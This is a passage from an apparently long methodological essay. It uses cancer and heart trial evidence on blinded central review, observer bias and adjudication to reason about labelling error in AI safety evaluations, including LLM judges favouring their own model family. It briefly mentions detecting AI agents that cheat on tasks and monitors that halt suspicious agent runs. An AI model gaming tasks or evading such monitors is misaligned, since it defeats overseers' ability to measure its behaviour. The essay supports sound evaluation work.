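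The 36 percent figure is too uncertain to use for correcting another study. Ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. In the 12 trials where each patient had both assessments, the average ratio was 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94), which is a smaller bias but still enough to make a useless treatment look mildly effective.

### How a model's identity reaches the labeller

Recent research on whether hiding a model's name removes bias has mostly tested automated judges rather than people. *UDA* (2025), which presents a method for correcting judges' biases, reports that in earlier experiments large models favoured their own answers less when they saw real names instead of aliases, while smaller models favoured theirs more. A team that shows the names therefore can't correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount afterwards, and hiding them is easier.

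Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't change the writing, so automated judges may still favour their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight automated judges ranked eight unsigned answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges ranked them. Differences in quality can't explain this gap, because all the judges ranked the same answers. But the average includes each judge's own answer, so the gap may reflect a preference for that answer more than for those of related models. Giving judges written criteria barely reduced their preference for their own answers, from 1.26 positions to 1.22.

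In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. Judges from all four families supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler measure, whether a judge preferred its own family to the others, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

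The cause may be familiarity. Language models assign a probability to any text, and answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as other answers. Allowing for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61 percent, whereas a general measure of stylistic similarity didn't predict the effect. However, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies both style and the data from the last stage of a judge's training as influences on how strongly it prefers its own answers. Either way, a team can't remove the cue by deleting a signature, and rewriting the replies to disguise them might change the content the labeller is supposed to judge.

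Judges in those experiments mostly chose the better answer, whereas safety labels usually rate a single reply. The evidence of favouritism is more mixed for single replies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, but one small Llama model marked its own answers down. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found some bias even when judges checked objective criteria, though much less than when they compared two answers. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias.

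Other studies did not find that judges favour their own model family. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a judge based on the model 5.6 Luna gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874, while a Sonnet 5 judge gave them 0.861. The gap was larger for Sonnet's answers, which the Luna judge scored at 0.886 and the Sonnet judge at 0.864, so the Luna judge was more lenient overall and did not favour its own model. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, calculated each model's failure rate under each judge separately and found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own family.

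*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots as mental-health counsellors, also reports no favouritism by judges towards models from their own family, but its test could easily have missed it. A GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed on whether a reply was harmful for 60 percent of replies from a GPT model and 62 percent of replies from a Gemini model. If each judge were lenient towards its own family's replies, agreement would fall for both models, and the two figures could still be nearly equal. Counting how often each judge called each family's replies harmful would have been more informative.

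For a safety team, the risk is plausible, but its size is unknown. A judge that is lenient toward its own model family would miss more of that family's failures. When failures are rare, those misses matter less than extra false alarms against a rival model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, warns that models may format refusals differently from other answers, and that format affects judges' verdicts. A judge from any family could therefore have a different error rate on a model that refuses often.

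Human reviewers may have a more ordinary reason to favour a model, such as a job with its developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. No one has tested whether such ties change safety labels. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, where the ratio was 0.51 in the 14 industry-funded trials and 0.88 in the other seven. However, the intervals overlap widely, and funding is weak evidence of who employed the assessors. Hiding the model's name is still a sensible precaution, because a reviewer who can't tell which model is their employer's can't easily favour it.

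Differential error can also arise when a judge applies the same standard to every model. A judge looking for cheating may be more suspicious of a clumsy but honest failure than of an honest success, and weaker models fail more often. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes. On its test task, a Gemini model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and a smaller model in 2 of 10. Suppose a judge wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest failures and 0.5 percent of honest successes. It would raise false alarms on about 1 percent of the Gemini model's honest attempts and 4 percent of the smaller model's.

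Blinding can't correct that kind of error, so a team also needs to measure the false-alarm rate separately for each model. To do this, a blinded expert can relabel a random sample of each model's conversations, including ones that the first labeller called safe. The team can check the blinding by asking labellers to guess which model wrote each reply. If they guess right more often than chance, removing the names has not fully hidden which model they are judging.

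## Evidence from cancer trials on comparisons and absolute rates

Labelling errors that affect two models equally can leave their ranking unchanged but make both failure rates wrong. Cancer trials are a good place to see this because, in many of them, the patients' own doctors and a central team of radiologists judge the same scans. These trials report both how many patients each treatment helped and how the treatments compared.

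### How doctors judge a scan

Most of these trials report progression-free survival, the response rate, or both. Progression-free survival is the time from the start of the trial until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount or disappear. For solid tumours, doctors usually judge both outcomes with a set of rules called RECIST 1.1.

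Before treatment starts, a reader chooses up to five tumours, no more than two in any one organ, and adds up their diameters. The patient has responded if the total later falls by at least 30 percent. The cancer has progressed if the total rises by at least 20 percent and at least 5 millimetres from its lowest point, if a new tumour appears, or if unmeasured tumours have clearly grown.

If the lowest total was 50 millimetres, progression begins at 60. At the next scan, one reader measures 59 millimetres and another 61, and only the second records progression. The readers may also be measuring different tumours, which matters because some tumours in a patient can grow while others shrink. They must also judge whether a faint new spot is a tumour and whether an unmeasured tumour has "clearly" grown. Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Setting the standard* that two competent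 readers can disagree for these reasons without either making an error.

INTEGRATE, a trial of the drug regorafenib for cancers of the stomach and gullet, had cases of both kinds. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with new fluid in the abdomen, which one radiologist counted as progression and another did not. In a second patient, the readers disagreed because they had followed different tumours.

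The patient's own doctor also knows things that a scan doesn't show, while a central reader usually sees only the scans. If a blood test has just revealed liver trouble, the doctor may decide that an unclear spot on the liver is a new tumour. Conversely, a central reader may count a spot on the lung as progression when the doctor knows that the patient has an infection.

### Disagreement over more than one patient in six

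Goldmacher's team, most of whom have worked for the drug company Merck, compared site doctors' labels with central readers' labels in 39 trials of Merck's immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab. For 17.7 percent of 20,908 patients, only one side ever recorded progression. The rate ranged from 11.8 percent in melanoma to 22.8 percent in liver cancer.

Disagreement was almost equally common in trials that hid the treatment from the site doctors (17.6 percent) and in open trials (17.8 percent). This is only limited evidence against bias, because if doctors in open trials recorded progression too late on the new drug and too early on the old one, the total number of disagreements could stay the same. Goldmacher and colleagues didn't compare the treatment groups. In slides published by Brookings (2012), an industry working group reported that how closely the two hazard ratios matched was related to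 the difference in disagreement between the treatment groups, but not to the overall rate of disagreement.

In 66 percent of the disagreements over progression, only the site doctor had recorded progression. As a result, the share of patients recorded as having progression was almost 6 percentage points higher for site doctors than for central readers. They also disagreed about whether 12.2 percent of 21,520 patients had responded to treatment, but these disagreements went about equally often in each direction, so both sets of labels would have given nearly the same overall response rate.

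As in the ENOS stroke trial, disagreement can also be low simply because there are few positive cases. The two sides disagreed about whether there was a response in 5.4 percent of patients with liver cancer and 20.0 percent of those with cervical cancer. But the central readers found responses in only 15.1 percent of the liver patients, compared with 61.5 percent of the cervical patients. For every 100 responders, the number of disagreements was similar, at about 36 in liver cancer and 33 in cervical cancer. An AI team can allow for this by dividing its disagreements by the number of failures instead of the number of replies.

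The melanoma trials had the least disagreement about progression. They were also the only trials that gave the central readers clinical information, about skin tumours that doctors had found by examining the patient. There were only four of these trials, and melanoma differs from other cancers in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that the extra information reduced disagreement. Still, it takes an AI team little effort to show its expert everything the first labeller saw.

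How much disagreement a review finds also depends on what the reviewer reads. In INTEGRATE, blinded reviewers worked mostly from written scan reports and measurement sheets, and disagreed with the site on 8 of 147 patients (5.4 percent). When radiologists read the actual scans of 20 patients, the first disagreed with the site on at least 6, and a second sided with the site on 4 of those 6. An expert who reads a labeller's summary instead of the conversation will probably also find fewer errors, because the summary leaves out whatever the labeller overlooked.

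### Different response rates and the same comparison

Tang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review (BICR)*, pooled 70 studies of blood cancers. On average, the ratio of the site doctors' hazard ratio for progression-free survival to the central readers' was 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03). In all 33 comparisons where progression-free survival was the main outcome, the two sets of labels led to the same conclusion about statistical significance, with 26 results significant and 7 not.

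The response rates agreed less well. In 23 comparisons between two treatments, site doctors recorded more responses than central readers in both groups. The odds of a recorded response were 1.23 times as high with site doctors as with central readers for the new treatment (1.02 to 1.48) and 1.30 times as high for the control treatment (1.09 to 1.55). But the odds ratio between the two groups was almost the same, with the site doctors' ratio 0.99 times the central readers' (0.85 to 1.14).

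To see what this means for a single trial, imagine that central readers find a response in 40 percent of patients on the new drug and 25 percent on the old one. With Tang's averages, the site doctors would find about 45 and 30 percent. At least one pair of rates must be wrong, and a patient who asks how likely the drug is to work will hear a different answer depending on who read the scans. But the new drug is ahead by 15 percentage points either way. (Dividing 1.23 by 1.30 gives 0.95 rather than 0.99, because Tang and colleagues pooled the trials separately for each figure.)

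The comparison might have held only because many blood cancers show up in laboratory tests, which leave less room for opinion than scans. However, *Evaluation bias in objective response rate and disease control rate* found nearly the same pattern in 28 large trials of solid tumours with 17,466 patients. The odds of site doctors recording a response were about 1.23 times those of central readers with the new treatment and 1.27 times with the control, and the comparison between the groups changed by only about 2 percent.

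The errors cancel because the same doctors judge both groups with the same habits. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports the counts for one ovarian cancer trial. Central readers rejected the site's finding of progression for 8 patients (7 percent) in one group and 13 (8 percent) in the other. They also found progression that the sites had missed in 1 patient in the first group and 2 in the second. The evidence for a difference between the treatments became slightly weaker but remained very strong.

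Tang's perfect agreement on significance probably overstates slightly how reliable the site doctors are. In some trials, the central readers may only have confirmed progressions that the site had already reported. Another 6 of 76 trials did both readings but published only one, perhaps because the two disagreed. Several of the researchers work for Pfizer, which would save money if regulators asked for less central review.

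### Trials without a comparison group

Early cancer trials often give every patient the new drug and measure how many respond. Regulators sometimes approve drugs based on these results, even though errors in measuring response can't cancel out without a second group to compare against.

Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, compared site doctors' and central readers' response rates in 17 mid-stage (phase 2) trials, most of which had no comparison group. On average, the site doctors' rate was 1.24 times the central readers' (1.005 to 1.478). Part of that excess comes from averaging the ratios directly. If site doctors find twice as many responses in one trial and half as many in another, the plain average is 1.25, although neither side is more generous overall. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, as most meta-analyses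 do, lowers the 1.24 to about 1.14.

They attribute the excess to two things: doctors judge a response from a few early scans, and a partial response is hard to tell from a tumour that has merely stopped growing. Progression takes longer, so the two sides have more scans to help them agree.

Other studies found no such excess. In Tang's 29 blood cancer studies without a comparison group, the odds of site doctors recording a response were 1.02 times those of central readers (0.90 to 1.17). *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* also found no difference. It covers trials behind recent US approvals of drugs for solid tumours, and many of those trials had no comparison group. Trials that led to an approval may be better run than most, and their doctors may have expected close inspection. Together, these studies don't show that site doctors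 usually inflate response rates when there is no comparison group.

But a reassuring average doesn't help much in deciding about one drug. In the phase 2 trials, the site doctors' response rate ranged from a third of the central readers' rate to four times that rate. The highest ratio comes from 97 patients with kidney cancer who began treatment on sorafenib. Site doctors counted 21 responses (22 percent), and central readers counted 5 (5 percent). If a company had decided to continue only with drugs to which at least 15 percent of patients responded, it would have continued with sorafenib based on the site doctors' count and dropped it based on the central readers'.

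That kidney cancer trial also had a group of 92 patients who began on interferon, and the errors didn't cancel when the two groups were compared. Site doctors counted 14 responses in the interferon group and central readers counted 8. Sorafenib's response rate was higher than interferon's under the site doctors' labels (22 versus 15 percent) but lower under the central readers' (5 versus 9 percent). With so few responders, chance could account for either gap, but a comparison group doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold under different labelers.

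Dello Russo and Navarra also examined 21 larger (phase 3) trials, in which the site doctors' response rates averaged 1.20 times the central readers'. The excess appeared in both groups. In the four trials that reported an odds ratio between the treatments, the site doctors' ratio averaged only 4 percent higher than the central readers', with an interval that included no difference.

### Open trials and comparisons that changed

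In an open trial, a doctor may hesitate to record progression in a patient on a promising new drug, or record it early in a patient on the old drug who could then switch. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)*, looked for this kind of differential error in trials with more than 32,000 patients. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* did so in 92 reports of open trials for solid tumours. The table sets their results beside Tang's. Each figure is the site doctors' hazard ratio for progression-free survival divided by the central readers', so a value below 1 means that the new treatment looked better to the site doctors. (Lian and colleagues divide the other way round, so the table inverts their figures.)

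| Trials | Site doctors blinded | Open trials |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cancers (Tang) | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.18) | 0.95 (0.87 to 1.03) |
| Roche's own trials (Lian) | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.04) | 0.94 (0.90 to 0.98) |
| Solid tumours (*Detection bias*) | not studied | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) |

In all three studies, which may share some trials, site doctors in open trials made the new treatment look about 5 percent better than central readers did. If the central readers' hazard ratio is 0.70, the site doctors' would be about 0.66, which would rarely change a decision. The blinded trials show no such bias, but the intervals are too wide to be sure that blinding is the reason.

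Immunotherapy trials may be more vulnerable. *Detection bias* found a ratio of 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) in 12 open trials of checkpoint inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes pembrolizumab, but the difference between drug types was not statistically significant. D'Ambrosio, Salomone and colleagues, in *Blinded independent central review versus local investigator assessment of PFS in RCTs*, also found a statistically significant difference between central and local readings in immunotherapy trials. They recommend using both, especially in open trials.

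The central readers' and the site's estimates often differed by much more than 5 percent in individual trials. In 17 of Lian's 55 comparisons, the central readers' estimate was more than 15 percent less favourable to the new treatment, and in 3 it was at least 15 percent more favourable. The large shifts towards a weaker effect were about twice as common in open trials as in blinded ones, and they tended to occur in smaller trials. Of the 46 comparisons with a planned formal test, 40 had the same result under both sets of labels, five were significant only under the site's labels, and one was significant only under the central readers'.

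In solid tumour trials from many companies, central and local assessments also agreed on average but led to different conclusions in some trials. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic bias between blinded independent central review and local assessment*, covered 76 phase 3 trials with 45,688 patients and found no systematic bias. But Dello Russo and Navarra note that the two assessments led to inconsistent conclusions about progression-free survival in ten of those trials, and that the local assessment gave the more favourable hazard ratio in seven of the ten.

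Such shifts may be hard to see in a pooled analysis. Like the analysis of the pooled stroke trials, *Detection bias* at first treated the two readings of each trial as if they came from different patients, and found no more variation between trials than chance would produce. When the researchers allowed for the overlap, the average stayed at 0.95 but the variation between trials grew. Results were also missing. Of 149 reports of trials in which both sides had judged progression, only 92 gave usable results from both. The team sent 121 emails asking for details, but only one reply gave enough information. If companies are less willing to publish readings that disagree, the true bias in open trials could be larger than 5 percent.

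Lian and colleagues, who work for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, argue that central review didn't determine the company's decisions even when it changed whether a result was significant. Roche applied for approval in two of the five cases that were significant only under the site's labels, and regulators granted it. It dropped the other three because the benefit was borderline, survival data offered little support and the drugs had side effects. It also didn't apply in the one case that was significant only under the central labels. This is fair evidence that companies look at more than one result, but it can't show what Roche would have done with the three borderline drugs without a central reading.

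Sjoquist and colleagues simulated how much one-sided error it would take to distort a small trial. The new drug's true hazard ratio in the simulations was 0.67. When they moved progression four weeks later for a tenth of the patients on the new drug and four weeks earlier for a tenth of those on placebo, the measured ratio fell to 0.60. With a fifth of each group, it fell to 0.54. Four weeks was a long time in these trials, because half the placebo patients progressed within that period. The real INTEGRATE trial, which was blinded, found a large effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.39 using the site's dates and 0.40 after central review.

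### Patients who leave follow-up

Central review can also make an absolute rate less accurate. Once a site doctor records progression, the patient usually stops the treatment and has no more scans for the trial. If the central reader sees no progression on the last scan, nobody can find out when that reader would have recorded it.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients have a scan after six months. Site doctors record progression in 20 of them, and the central readers agree on 12 of those. The other 8 leave follow-up. Three months later, the central readers find progression in 16 of the 80 patients who remain. The usual method of drawing a survival curve assumes the 8 who left would have done as well as the 80 who stayed. It multiplies the 88 percent who were free of progression at six months by the 80 percent who stayed free of it afterwards, which gives 70 percent at nine months. But the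 8 weren't typical, since their own doctors thought the cancer was already growing. If all of them would have progressed by nine months, the correct figure is 64 percent.

Stone, Gebski and colleagues (2018), in *Exaggeration of PFS by blinded, independent, central review (BICR)*, found large gaps of this kind in three ovarian cancer trials. Among patients on the active drug, median progression-free survival was 6 to 11 months longer by the central readers' assessment than by the site doctors'. Their simulations suggest that the true central median usually lies between the two. The hazard ratio was much less affected, so here too the comparison was more reliable than the absolute figures. Stone and colleagues called for better statistical methods to handle the bias, but Lavery and Panageas (2019) responded that suitable ones already exist.

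Some trials avoid the problem by having a central reader check the scans as soon as a site doctor records progression. If the central reader doesn't confirm it, the doctor is asked to consider continuing the treatment and the scans. In Goldmacher's data, site doctors and central readers disagreed about progression in 17.3 percent of patients in trials with this check and 20.2 percent in trials without it. The check may have made doctors more careful, but some of the difference could have arisen because central readers recorded progression on later scans.

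Tests of AI agents can have the same gap in their data. Suppose a monitor stops an agent's run whenever it flags a suspicious command, and an expert later decides that some of those commands were harmless. The team might then count these runs as safe, although the agent never finished them and could have done something worse ten steps later. The failure rate based on the expert's labels would be too low, and if the monitor stopped one model more often than another, the comparison between them would also be skewed. A team can prevent this by letting flagged runs continue in a sealed test environment, or by resuming the runs that the expert clears from where they stopped.

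### Ranking two models and clearing a threshold

Ranking two AI models is much like comparing two drugs in a trial. If the same blinded labellers read both models' answers to the same prompts, a labeller who is strict about crisis hotline numbers will be strict with both. Releasing a model only if its failure rate is below a fixed threshold is more like running a trial without a comparison group, because a strict or lenient labeller directly changes the measured rate.

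For example, a company might require that fewer than 2 percent of a model's replies be unsafe. Its first-line labellers mark 2.4 percent of the new model's replies and 4.8 percent of the old model's as unsafe. An expert then overturns a quarter of the unsafe labels for each model, which lowers the rates to 1.8 and 3.6 percent. The new model's rate is half the old model's under either set of labels, but it falls below 2 percent only after the expert's review. The company would not have needed the expert if it only wanted to know which model was safer.

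Real errors won't always stay in proportion like this. When failures are rare, even equal false-alarm rates can shrink the ratio between two models' measured failure rates, as the misclassification formula showed. Cancer trials seldom face this problem when measuring response rates, because at least 15 percent of patients responded in every type of cancer in Goldmacher's data. Equal error rates can't reverse the order of two models except by chance, as long as the labellers do better than guessing. The cancer evidence therefore supports skipping expert review when a team wants to know which model is safer, but not when it wants to know how many times safer.

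The evidence from cancer trials also applies better to wide gaps between models than to narrow ones. A labeller who can recognise the models is like a doctor in an open trial, where the average bias was about 5 percent and more than a third of Lian's comparisons shifted by over 15 percent towards a weaker effect. If labellers of AI replies were equally biased, they could easily create a 10 percent gap between two equally safe models, but probably not a twofold one. No study has measured this bias for AI labels on a comparable scale, so a team that ranks two close models should have somebody check the labels blind.

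Some claims look like comparisons but lack a proper comparison group. A company may report that its new model fails in 2 percent of conversations, down from 4 percent in last year's test. If the labellers or the rubric changed in between, the two rates can differ even if the models are equally safe. The company should have the people who label the new model's replies also relabel the old model's, with the two sets mixed together. Lian and colleagues advise trials to store their scans for review if doubts arise later, and conversations are far cheaper to store than scans.

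A company could also replace its fixed threshold with a requirement that the new model be safer than the one in use. Labelling errors would then matter less, because most of them would affect both models. But this works only if the old model was safe enough. If the old chatbot missed one suicidal user in five, a new one with half that failure rate would still miss one in ten.

A developer who claims that a model fails to give a crisis number in fewer than 1 percent of crisis conversations needs an accurate absolute rate. Expert review is most useful here when the measured rate is close enough to 1 percent for contested labels to decide whether the claim holds. The developer then has to know whether the expert's labels are more accurate than the original ones. Goldmacher and colleagues say their data can't show whether a disagreement was one reader's error or two reasonable interpretations.

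## Heart trials that test whether the committee was right

When a central reader disagrees with a cancer patient's doctor, the scans alone can't show who is right. In heart trials, researchers can sometimes check a committee's decisions against what happened to the patients afterwards, because a heart attack makes death more likely in the following months. If the committee is right, patients whose reported heart attacks it rejected should on average do about as well as patients who never had one. Patients whose heart attacks the committee added after the site doctor missed them should do worse, much like patients whose heart attack nobody disputes.

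Researchers compare death rates in four groups of patients, defined by whether only the site doctor, only the committee, both or neither recorded a heart attack. The two groups on which the doctor and committee agreed show the death rates to expect with and without a heart attack. Counting deaths from any cause avoids the need for another expert ruling on why a patient died. But the test works only for groups. Most people survive the six months after a heart attack, so one patient's survival is weak evidence about that patient's label.

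The label also has to come before the outcome. A doctor whose patient dies suddenly may write "heart attack" because of the death, and labels assigned this way will appear to predict death very well.

### Added and rejected heart attacks in PURSUIT

*Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* (Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, 2001) reports this comparison for PURSUIT, a trial of the anti-clotting drug eptifibatide. The trial's 10,948 patients had come to hospital with a heart attack or with chest pain that can precede one. A computer search of their records flagged 5,005 patients with signs of a new attack, such as a rise in heart enzymes, which leak into the blood from damaged muscle. A blinded committee reviewed them all.

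The committee added 816 heart attacks that site doctors had not reported and rejected 167 that they had reported, although both used the same written definition.

| Who recorded a heart attack | Patients | Died within 30 days | Died within 6 months | Died after day 30, of those still alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site doctor and committee | 599 | 22.0% | 27.7% | 7% |
| Committee only (added) | 816 | 7.2% | 12.6% | 6% |
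| Site doctor only (rejected) | 167 | 24.0% | 26.3% | 3% |
| Neither | 9,366 | 1.7% | 3.8% | 2% |

The six-month figures probably overstate how wrong the committee was to reject those 167 attacks. Over those six months, the patients died almost as often as those with an undisputed attack, but nearly all of the deaths came in the first 30 days. For 29 of the 167, the site doctor had suspected a heart attack at the time of death, with no symptoms, heart tracing or blood test to support it. Of the other 138 patients, about 11, or 8 percent, died within 30 days, which is close to the rate for the added attacks. The rulings on the 29 also didn't affect PURSUIT's main result, which counted patients who died or had a heart attack and so included these 29 under both sets of labels.

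Deaths after day 30 are a fairer test, and they support the committee's decisions. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows that patients whose reported attack the committee rejected died at about the same rate as patients with no attack. However, their 3 percent death rate is based on only about four deaths, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent. These patients may therefore have been at as much risk as any other group in the table.

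The evidence is much stronger for the heart attacks that the committee added, which the site doctors had not reported. These patients were in real danger. About 44 of them died between day 30 and six months, when only about 16 would have died at the rate of patients with no attack.

Some kinds of ruling can't be checked against later deaths. In 64 of the 167 rejected cases, the patient had a real heart attack, but it was the one that had brought them into the trial, and the rules counted only new attacks. Such a patient may well die of that attack, and the committee would still have been right to reject the case.

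### Why the site doctors had missed so many

A third of the added attacks (271) were rises in heart enzymes without symptoms or changes on the heart tracing. Another 289 followed bypass surgery or a procedure to open a blocked artery, both of which can raise enzymes. Doctors often call a small rise an "enzyme leak" and don't treat it as a heart attack. The trial counted a rise as a heart attack if it was large enough, with a higher threshold after a procedure. Many of the site doctors had therefore probably seen the blood test and either disagreed with the definition or not thought to apply it.

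Another 217 cases look more like ordinary misses, because the patient had both symptoms and ECG or blood test evidence of a heart attack.

The death rates suggest that the committee's broader definition identified events that matter. They can't show that every small enzyme rise matters, because some of the 816 patients had clear heart attacks and others had doubtful ones. Mahaffey and colleagues also didn't adjust the rates for age or other illness. Patients whose enzymes rose after bypass surgery were ill enough to need the surgery, and might have had a higher risk of death anyway.

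A similar study, *Central Adjudication Identified Additional and Prognostically Important Myocardial Infarctions* (2019), partly deals with that objection. It covers CHAMPION PHOENIX, a trial of the anti-clotting drug cangrelor in 10,942 patients who were having a coronary artery opened. The committee found 462 patients with a heart attack in the first 48 hours, of whom the site doctors had reported only 92. After adjustment for the patients' condition at the start, the odds of dying within 30 days were 4.7 times as high for those with an attack that only the committee recorded (95 percent interval 1.9 to 11.3). But they were 15.4 times as high for the 51 patients whose attack the committee rejected (5.3 to 44.9). If some of those 51 were sudden deaths, as in PURSUIT, the higher figure is weak evidence that the committee was wrong, but it doesn't show that the committee was right. In both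 trials, the evidence supports the committee's additions better than its rejections.

### Better labels and a smaller benefit

In *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial*, Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues used each set of labels to calculate how well eptifibatide worked.

| Outcome within 30 days | Labels | Eptifibatide | Placebo | Reduction in risk | P |
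|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or heart attack | Site doctors | 8.1% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 0.0007 |
| Death or heart attack | Committee | 14.2% | 15.7% | 9.6% | 0.042 |
| Heart attack | Site doctors | 6.2% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 0.002 |
| Heart attack | Committee | 12.6% | 13.6% | 7.4% | 0.137 |

The committee's labels halved the drug's apparent benefit on the main outcome, a far bigger shift than the average in the pooled trials. They raised the recorded heart attack rate by 6.4 percentage points in the eptifibatide group and 5.8 points in the placebo group. Similar increases in both groups move the ratio of their rates towards 1. False alarms would have the same effect, but the later deaths suggest that many of these attacks were real. The drug apparently prevented some of the attacks that site doctors noticed, but few or none of those that only the committee found.

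Mahaffey and colleagues suspected that the smallest enzyme rises were diluting the drug's effect. Cardiologists re-reviewed 540 of the added attacks, excluding those that followed a procedure, and judged 98 doubtful. The doubtful share ranged from 2 percent in North America to 42 percent in Latin America. Removing these 98 raised eptifibatide's reduction in death or heart attack from 9.6 to about 11 percent, well short of the 19 percent based on the site doctors' diagnoses. So either the cardiologists missed many more false attacks in their second review, or most of the difference came from real attacks that the drug didn't prevent. The team had seen the trial's results before planning this review, though the reviewers were blinded.

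More accurate labels can therefore make two treatments look more alike. The same could happen in an AI evaluation if experts found subtle failures that two models commit equally often. The ratio of the models' failure rates would move towards 1 even if every added label was right. A reader might mistake that shift for noise, though it would come from a more complete count of failures.

In CHAMPION PHOENIX, cangrelor's odds ratio for heart attack was 0.72 (0.52 to 1.01) with the site doctors' labels and 0.80 (0.67 to 0.97) with the committee's. The estimated benefit was smaller with the committee's labels, but it was statistically significant because the committee counted three times as many heart attacks.

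### Rejected hospital stays in heart failure trials

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly or fills poorly. It is harder to label than a heart attack because its symptoms, breathlessness and fluid retention, can also occur in lung or kidney disease. In *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024) examined seven blinded trials, all sponsored by the drug company Novartis, with 46,691 patients in total. Committees confirmed between 62 and 88 percent of the hospital stays that site doctors had reported as being for heart failure.

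The table shows how many patients died, from any cause, for every 100 patients followed for a year.

| Trial | Stays confirmed | Deaths after a confirmed stay | Deaths after a rejected stay | Deaths with no reported stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIGM-HF | 68% | 17.1 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| ATMOSPHERE | 62% | 15.9 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| PARAGON-HF | 69% | 9.8 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| ASTRONAUT | 80% | 36.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 |
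| RELAX-AHF-2 | 88% | 41.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 |
| ALTITUDE | 62% | 10.9 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| NAVIGATOR | 73% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

The researchers counted a patient who went into hospital two years into a trial as having no reported stay until then, so those two years of survival didn't make hospital stays look safer than they were. They kept anyone who died on the day of admission in the group with no stay, which excluded most labels that a death might have prompted.

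In six of the seven trials, patients died at about the same rate after a hospital stay that the committee rejected as heart failure as after one it confirmed. ASTRONAUT may be an exception, but only 18 of its patients died after a rejected stay, and the intervals around its two rates overlap. Adjusting for age, kidney function and other conditions did not change the general pattern. If the committees had been separating real heart failure from something harmless, patients in the rejected group would have died at a much lower rate.

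The committees needed written evidence of symptoms, physical signs and treatment to confirm heart failure. In PARAGON-HF, almost 92 percent of the rejections happened because the hospital's papers didn't contain enough of this evidence. A doctor may have heard fluid in the patient's lungs and given the right drug without recording both, or the site may have sent only part of the notes. The committee had to reject such a case even if the patient had heart failure, so some rejections meant only that the diagnosis was not proven.

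The rejection rate also does not measure how often site doctors were wrong. Trial staff encourage doctors to report anything that might count, and prompt further reports when they find a suspicious entry in the records. A doctor who follows that advice will send in some cases expecting the committee to reject them.

Missing paperwork reduced the number of heart failure stays the committee could confirm. Wandel and colleagues found that the site doctors' labels usually gave more precise estimates of the effect on these stays because they counted more of them. In the middle trial, the committee would have needed about 30 percent more confirmed stays to match that precision. For cardiovascular deaths, the committee's labels gave slightly more precise estimates. The estimated effects were similar under both sets of labels, though they matched less closely for hospital stays alone than for deaths.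 In PARAGON-HF, a borderline result became positive with the site doctors' labels, and also with a second expert review that accepted probable cases.

Several of these researchers work for Novartis, which would save money if trials needed fewer committees. But Scott Solomon, who defended committees in the Duke debate, is also a co-author.

### What a death rate can't prove about a diagnosis

The similar death rates don't show that the rejected stays were really for heart failure. Wandel and colleagues point out that a hospital stay for any reason makes death more likely in patients like these, so a patient whom the committee correctly judged to have pneumonia might still die within the year. Comparing patients who had rejected stays with patients who had no reported stay therefore can't distinguish pneumonia from heart failure. A better comparison would include patients whose own doctors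 had sent them to hospital with pneumonia or a broken hip. If patients with rejected stays died more often than these patients, the committee had probably rejected real cases.

Treatment can also hide evidence that a diagnosis was correct. A patient whose doctor recognises heart failure will probably get drugs for it, and those drugs may prevent the death that would have confirmed the diagnosis. Among patients with equally severe heart failure, those diagnosed correctly might then live longer.

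Identifying which patients are likely to die is also not enough for a trial, because counting pneumonia as heart failure makes a heart failure drug look weaker, however dangerous the pneumonia is. Another possible check is whether a drug known to work prevents the disputed events about as well as the undisputed ones. That check requires many events and a drug whose effect nobody doubts. PURSUIT met neither requirement for the heart attacks that only its committee recorded, since nobody knew in advance whether eptifibatide should prevent them.

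### The dispute over PLATO

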